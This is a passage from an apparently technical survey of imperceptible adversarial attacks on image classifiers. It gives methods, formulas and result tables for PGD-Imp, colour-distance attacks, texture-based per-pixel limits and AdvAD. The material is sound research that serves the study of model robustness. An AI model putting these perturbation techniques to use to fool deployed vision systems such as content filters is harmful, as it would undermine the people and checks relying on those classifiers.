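After each step, the attack rounds the image to whole levels. It stops if at least one value has changed and the model misclassifies the image. With ε = 8 levels and 100 steps, the largest possible change first exceeds half a level, and so survives rounding, at step 25. On ResNet-50, the attack stopped after 34 steps on average, when the largest possible change is about 0.95 levels. The change therefore rounds to one level where the gradient kept its sign, and often to zero where the sign varied. The reported PSNR of 52.9 decibels corresponds to a one-level change in about a third of the values.

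Li and colleagues compared PGD-Imp with three attacks that use perceptual techniques, testing them all on the same 1,000 ImageNet images and ResNet-50. AdvDrop removes detail from the image's frequency spectrum, PerC-AL penalises colour differences, and SSAH favours changes to fine detail.

| Attack | Success | Largest change, in levels | ℓ2 norm | SSIM | LPIPS | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
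| AdvDrop | 96.8% | 16 | 3.17 | 0.987 | 0.0061 | 193 s |
| PerC-AL | 98.8% | 33 | 2.05 | 0.989 | 0.0029 | 4,085 s |
| SSAH | 99.7% | 8 | 2.65 | 0.991 | 0.0021 | 428 s |
| PGD-Imp | 100.0% | 1 | 0.89 | 0.999 | 0.0003 | 57 s |

The step schedule seems to matter little, since constant steps with the same stopping rule gave an ℓ2 norm of 0.96 instead of 0.89. The other three attacks ran with their default settings, so some of PGD-Imp's lead may come from a stopping rule they could also use.

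From these results, Li and colleagues argue that imperceptible attacks need no perceptual losses or extra modules. In their view, such an attack essentially has to push the image across the decision boundary with the smallest possible change, and a perturbation that does so will be imperceptible without them.

### Lowest cost by which measure?

The best reply is that "lowest cost" means nothing until the attacker chooses a measure of cost, and different measures favour different perturbations. Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, make that choice explicit. Their attack solves

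minimise D(x + δ, x) subject to the model being wrong

where D can be the ℓ1 norm, the ℓ2 norm, LPIPS or a colour distance.

The colour distance is CIEDE2000, a formula that manufacturers use to check displays and printed materials. According to Rony and colleagues, people generally cannot see a difference below 1, can see one between 1 and 2 on close inspection, and notice one between 2 and 10 at a glance. In 2020, Zhao, Liu and Larson put this distance in place of the ℓ2 norm in the Carlini–Wagner attack:

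minimise C(x, x + δ) + c · f(x + δ)

C combines the colour differences of all pixels, and f is the margin loss. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) reports that this allowed perturbations to have larger norms, produce higher confidence in the wrong class and transfer better to other models while remaining imperceptible. But optimising the formula takes a lot of computation, so *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2020) uses an older colour distance, which is just the Euclidean distance between two colours in a suitable colour space.

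*Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity* (2022), which introduced SSAH, shows that the perturbation with the smallest ℓ2 norm can be far from the smallest in colour difference. On ImageNet, the Carlini–Wagner attack, which minimises the ℓ2 norm, had a total colour difference of 152.5, while PerC-AL, Zhao and colleagues' faster attack, had one of 90.6. Both succeeded on about 99% of images.

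This disagreement may have no visible effect on ordinary networks. If the totals are ℓ2 lengths over 224 × 224 pixels, the typical difference per pixel is about 0.7 for Carlini–Wagner and 0.4 for PerC-AL, both below the threshold of 1. Li and colleagues are therefore probably right in practice about attacks meant only to make an undefended model give a wrong answer.

The choice of measure matters when the smallest successful perturbation is large enough to see. On Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the minimum-norm attack needed a median ℓ∞ change of about 8 levels. Redgrave and Czajka's participants noticed most perturbations of that size in bird photographs. An attacker who cannot make the perturbation smaller can still hide it in texture or less noticeable colours.

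Enhanced PGD's task probably lies between these cases. When Li and colleagues targeted the least likely class on ResNet-50, PGD-Imp succeeded on every image with an average ℓ2 norm of 1.42. By the linear estimates in the previous section, raising the confidence to 99.99% would multiply this by about 1.4 to 1.9, giving an ℓ2 norm of 2.0 to 2.7, or less than two levels per value on average, without a saliency map. Nobody has reported this test, and *CAMERAS* gives only a percentage reduction, so a direct comparison is impossible. But the estimate suggests that a stopping rule based on confidence could remove most of the visible noise by itself.

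Enhanced PGD fixes β at 50, but Rony and colleagues cite evidence that the best penalty weight varies by orders of magnitude between images and models. Their attack so adjusts the weight on the misclassification term at every step, raising it while the model classifies the image correctly and lowering it once the model is wrong. Sudden jumps in the weight made the attack unstable, so they smoothed the weight over time. For one handwritten digit, smoothing reduced the perturbation's final ℓ2 norm from 2.13 to 1.71.

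### Limits that follow the texture

Croce and Hein's 2019 attack gives each pixel its own limit, based on how much its surroundings vary. For colour j of pixel i, they compute the standard deviation over the pixel and its two horizontal neighbours, s_h, and over the pixel and its two vertical neighbours, s_v. The attack may then change the value only to

x′_ij = (1 + λ_i σ_ij) x_ij, where σ_ij = √min(s_h, s_v) and −κ ≤ λ_i ≤ κ

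All three colours of a pixel share the same λ, so the change mostly affects brightness and leaves the hue nearly the same. The table applies the formula to a value of 0.5 with an illustrative κ of 0.5.

| Surroundings | s_h | s_v | σ | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear sky | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 levels |
| Straight vertical edge | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 levels |
| Gravel | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 19 levels |

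Taking the smaller of the two deviations protects straight horizontal and vertical edges, where an altered pixel would stand out, whereas enhanced PGD does not protect them.

Croce and Hein combined these limits with a cap on the number of changed pixels, both in a black-box search and in a version of PGD. In one of their example photographs, changing 2.7% of the pixels left visible marks when the limit was the same everywhere, but not when the limits were local. The local limits also lowered the attack's success rate, to between 50% and 70% on ordinary networks.

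### AdvAD and shrinking steps

*AdvAD* borrows its procedure from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps. The attack mixes the photograph with fixed random noise and then removes that noise again. If nothing interferes, the original photograph returns exactly. At each step, AdvAD slightly alters the noise it is about to remove, in a direction that lowers the true class's probability F_y:

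noise′ = noise − √(1 − a_t) · ∇ log(1 − F_y)

The coefficient a_t rises toward 1 as the noise disappears. The attack needs no trained diffusion model, only the classifier under attack.

AdvAD limits how far the altered noise may stray from the original noise, instead of clipping the image. The individual limits add up to an ordinary ℓ∞ limit ξ on the final perturbation:

x_adv = x + Σ_t λ_t δ_t, with ‖x_adv − x‖∞ ≤ ξ

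where δ_t is the alteration at step t and λ_t its weight.

The loss also produces smaller gradients once the attack succeeds. The gradient of log(1 − F_y) with respect to the true class's logit is −F_y, while that of the usual cross-entropy loss is F_y − 1. When the true class's probability falls from 90% to 1%, the gradient of log(1 − F_y) shrinks in size from 0.9 to 0.01, while the cross-entropy gradient grows from 0.1 to 0.99. AdvAD uses the gradient itself instead of its sign, so its steps can shrink as well.

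AdvAD fooled four networks on an average of 99.9% of images, with an average ℓ2 norm of 1.34 and SSIM of 0.997. PGD-Imp was tested on a different set of networks, so these averages do not show which attack is better.

### How do the methods compare?

The norm column below compares attacks only when they were tested on the same model and data. Where no such comparison exists, it gives a single measured value. The last column shows what each attack requires of the wrong class.

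| Method | Information needed | Extra computation | Effect on the norm | Perceptual evidence | Fooling confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced PGD | gradients and activations | one CAMERAS map | 56.5% below plain PGD, norm unspecified | example images | 99.99% |
| FastJSMA | gradients | two gradients per class tried | ℓ2 of 9.19 on 196 pixels | none | any error |
| Saliency Attack | output scores | object detector, about 2,000 queries | ℓ2 86% below Square Attack, 3% due to the region | MAD, example images | any error |
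| Class activation ensemble | substitute networks' gradients and activations | maps from three networks | ℓ2 7% below VMI-FGSM | PSNR, SSIM | any error, or the target class |
| Saliency-guided step | a substitute network's gradients | one gradient map | no matched figure | SSIM | any error |
| Fast Minimum-Norm | gradients | adjusting ε | up to 9 points more success than PGD at equal ε | none | class just ahead |
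| PGD-Imp | gradients | none, fewer steps | ℓ2 65% below plain PGD at ε = 2/255 | SSIM, LPIPS | class just ahead |
| Local-variance limits | gradients or output scores | one pass over the image | a separate limit for each pixel | example images | any error |
| Colour distance | gradients | colour formula at every step | colour difference 41% below Carlini–Wagner | CIEDE2000, LPIPS | adjustable through κ |
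| AdvAD | gradients | noise schedule | average ℓ2 of 1.34 | PSNR, SSIM | any error |
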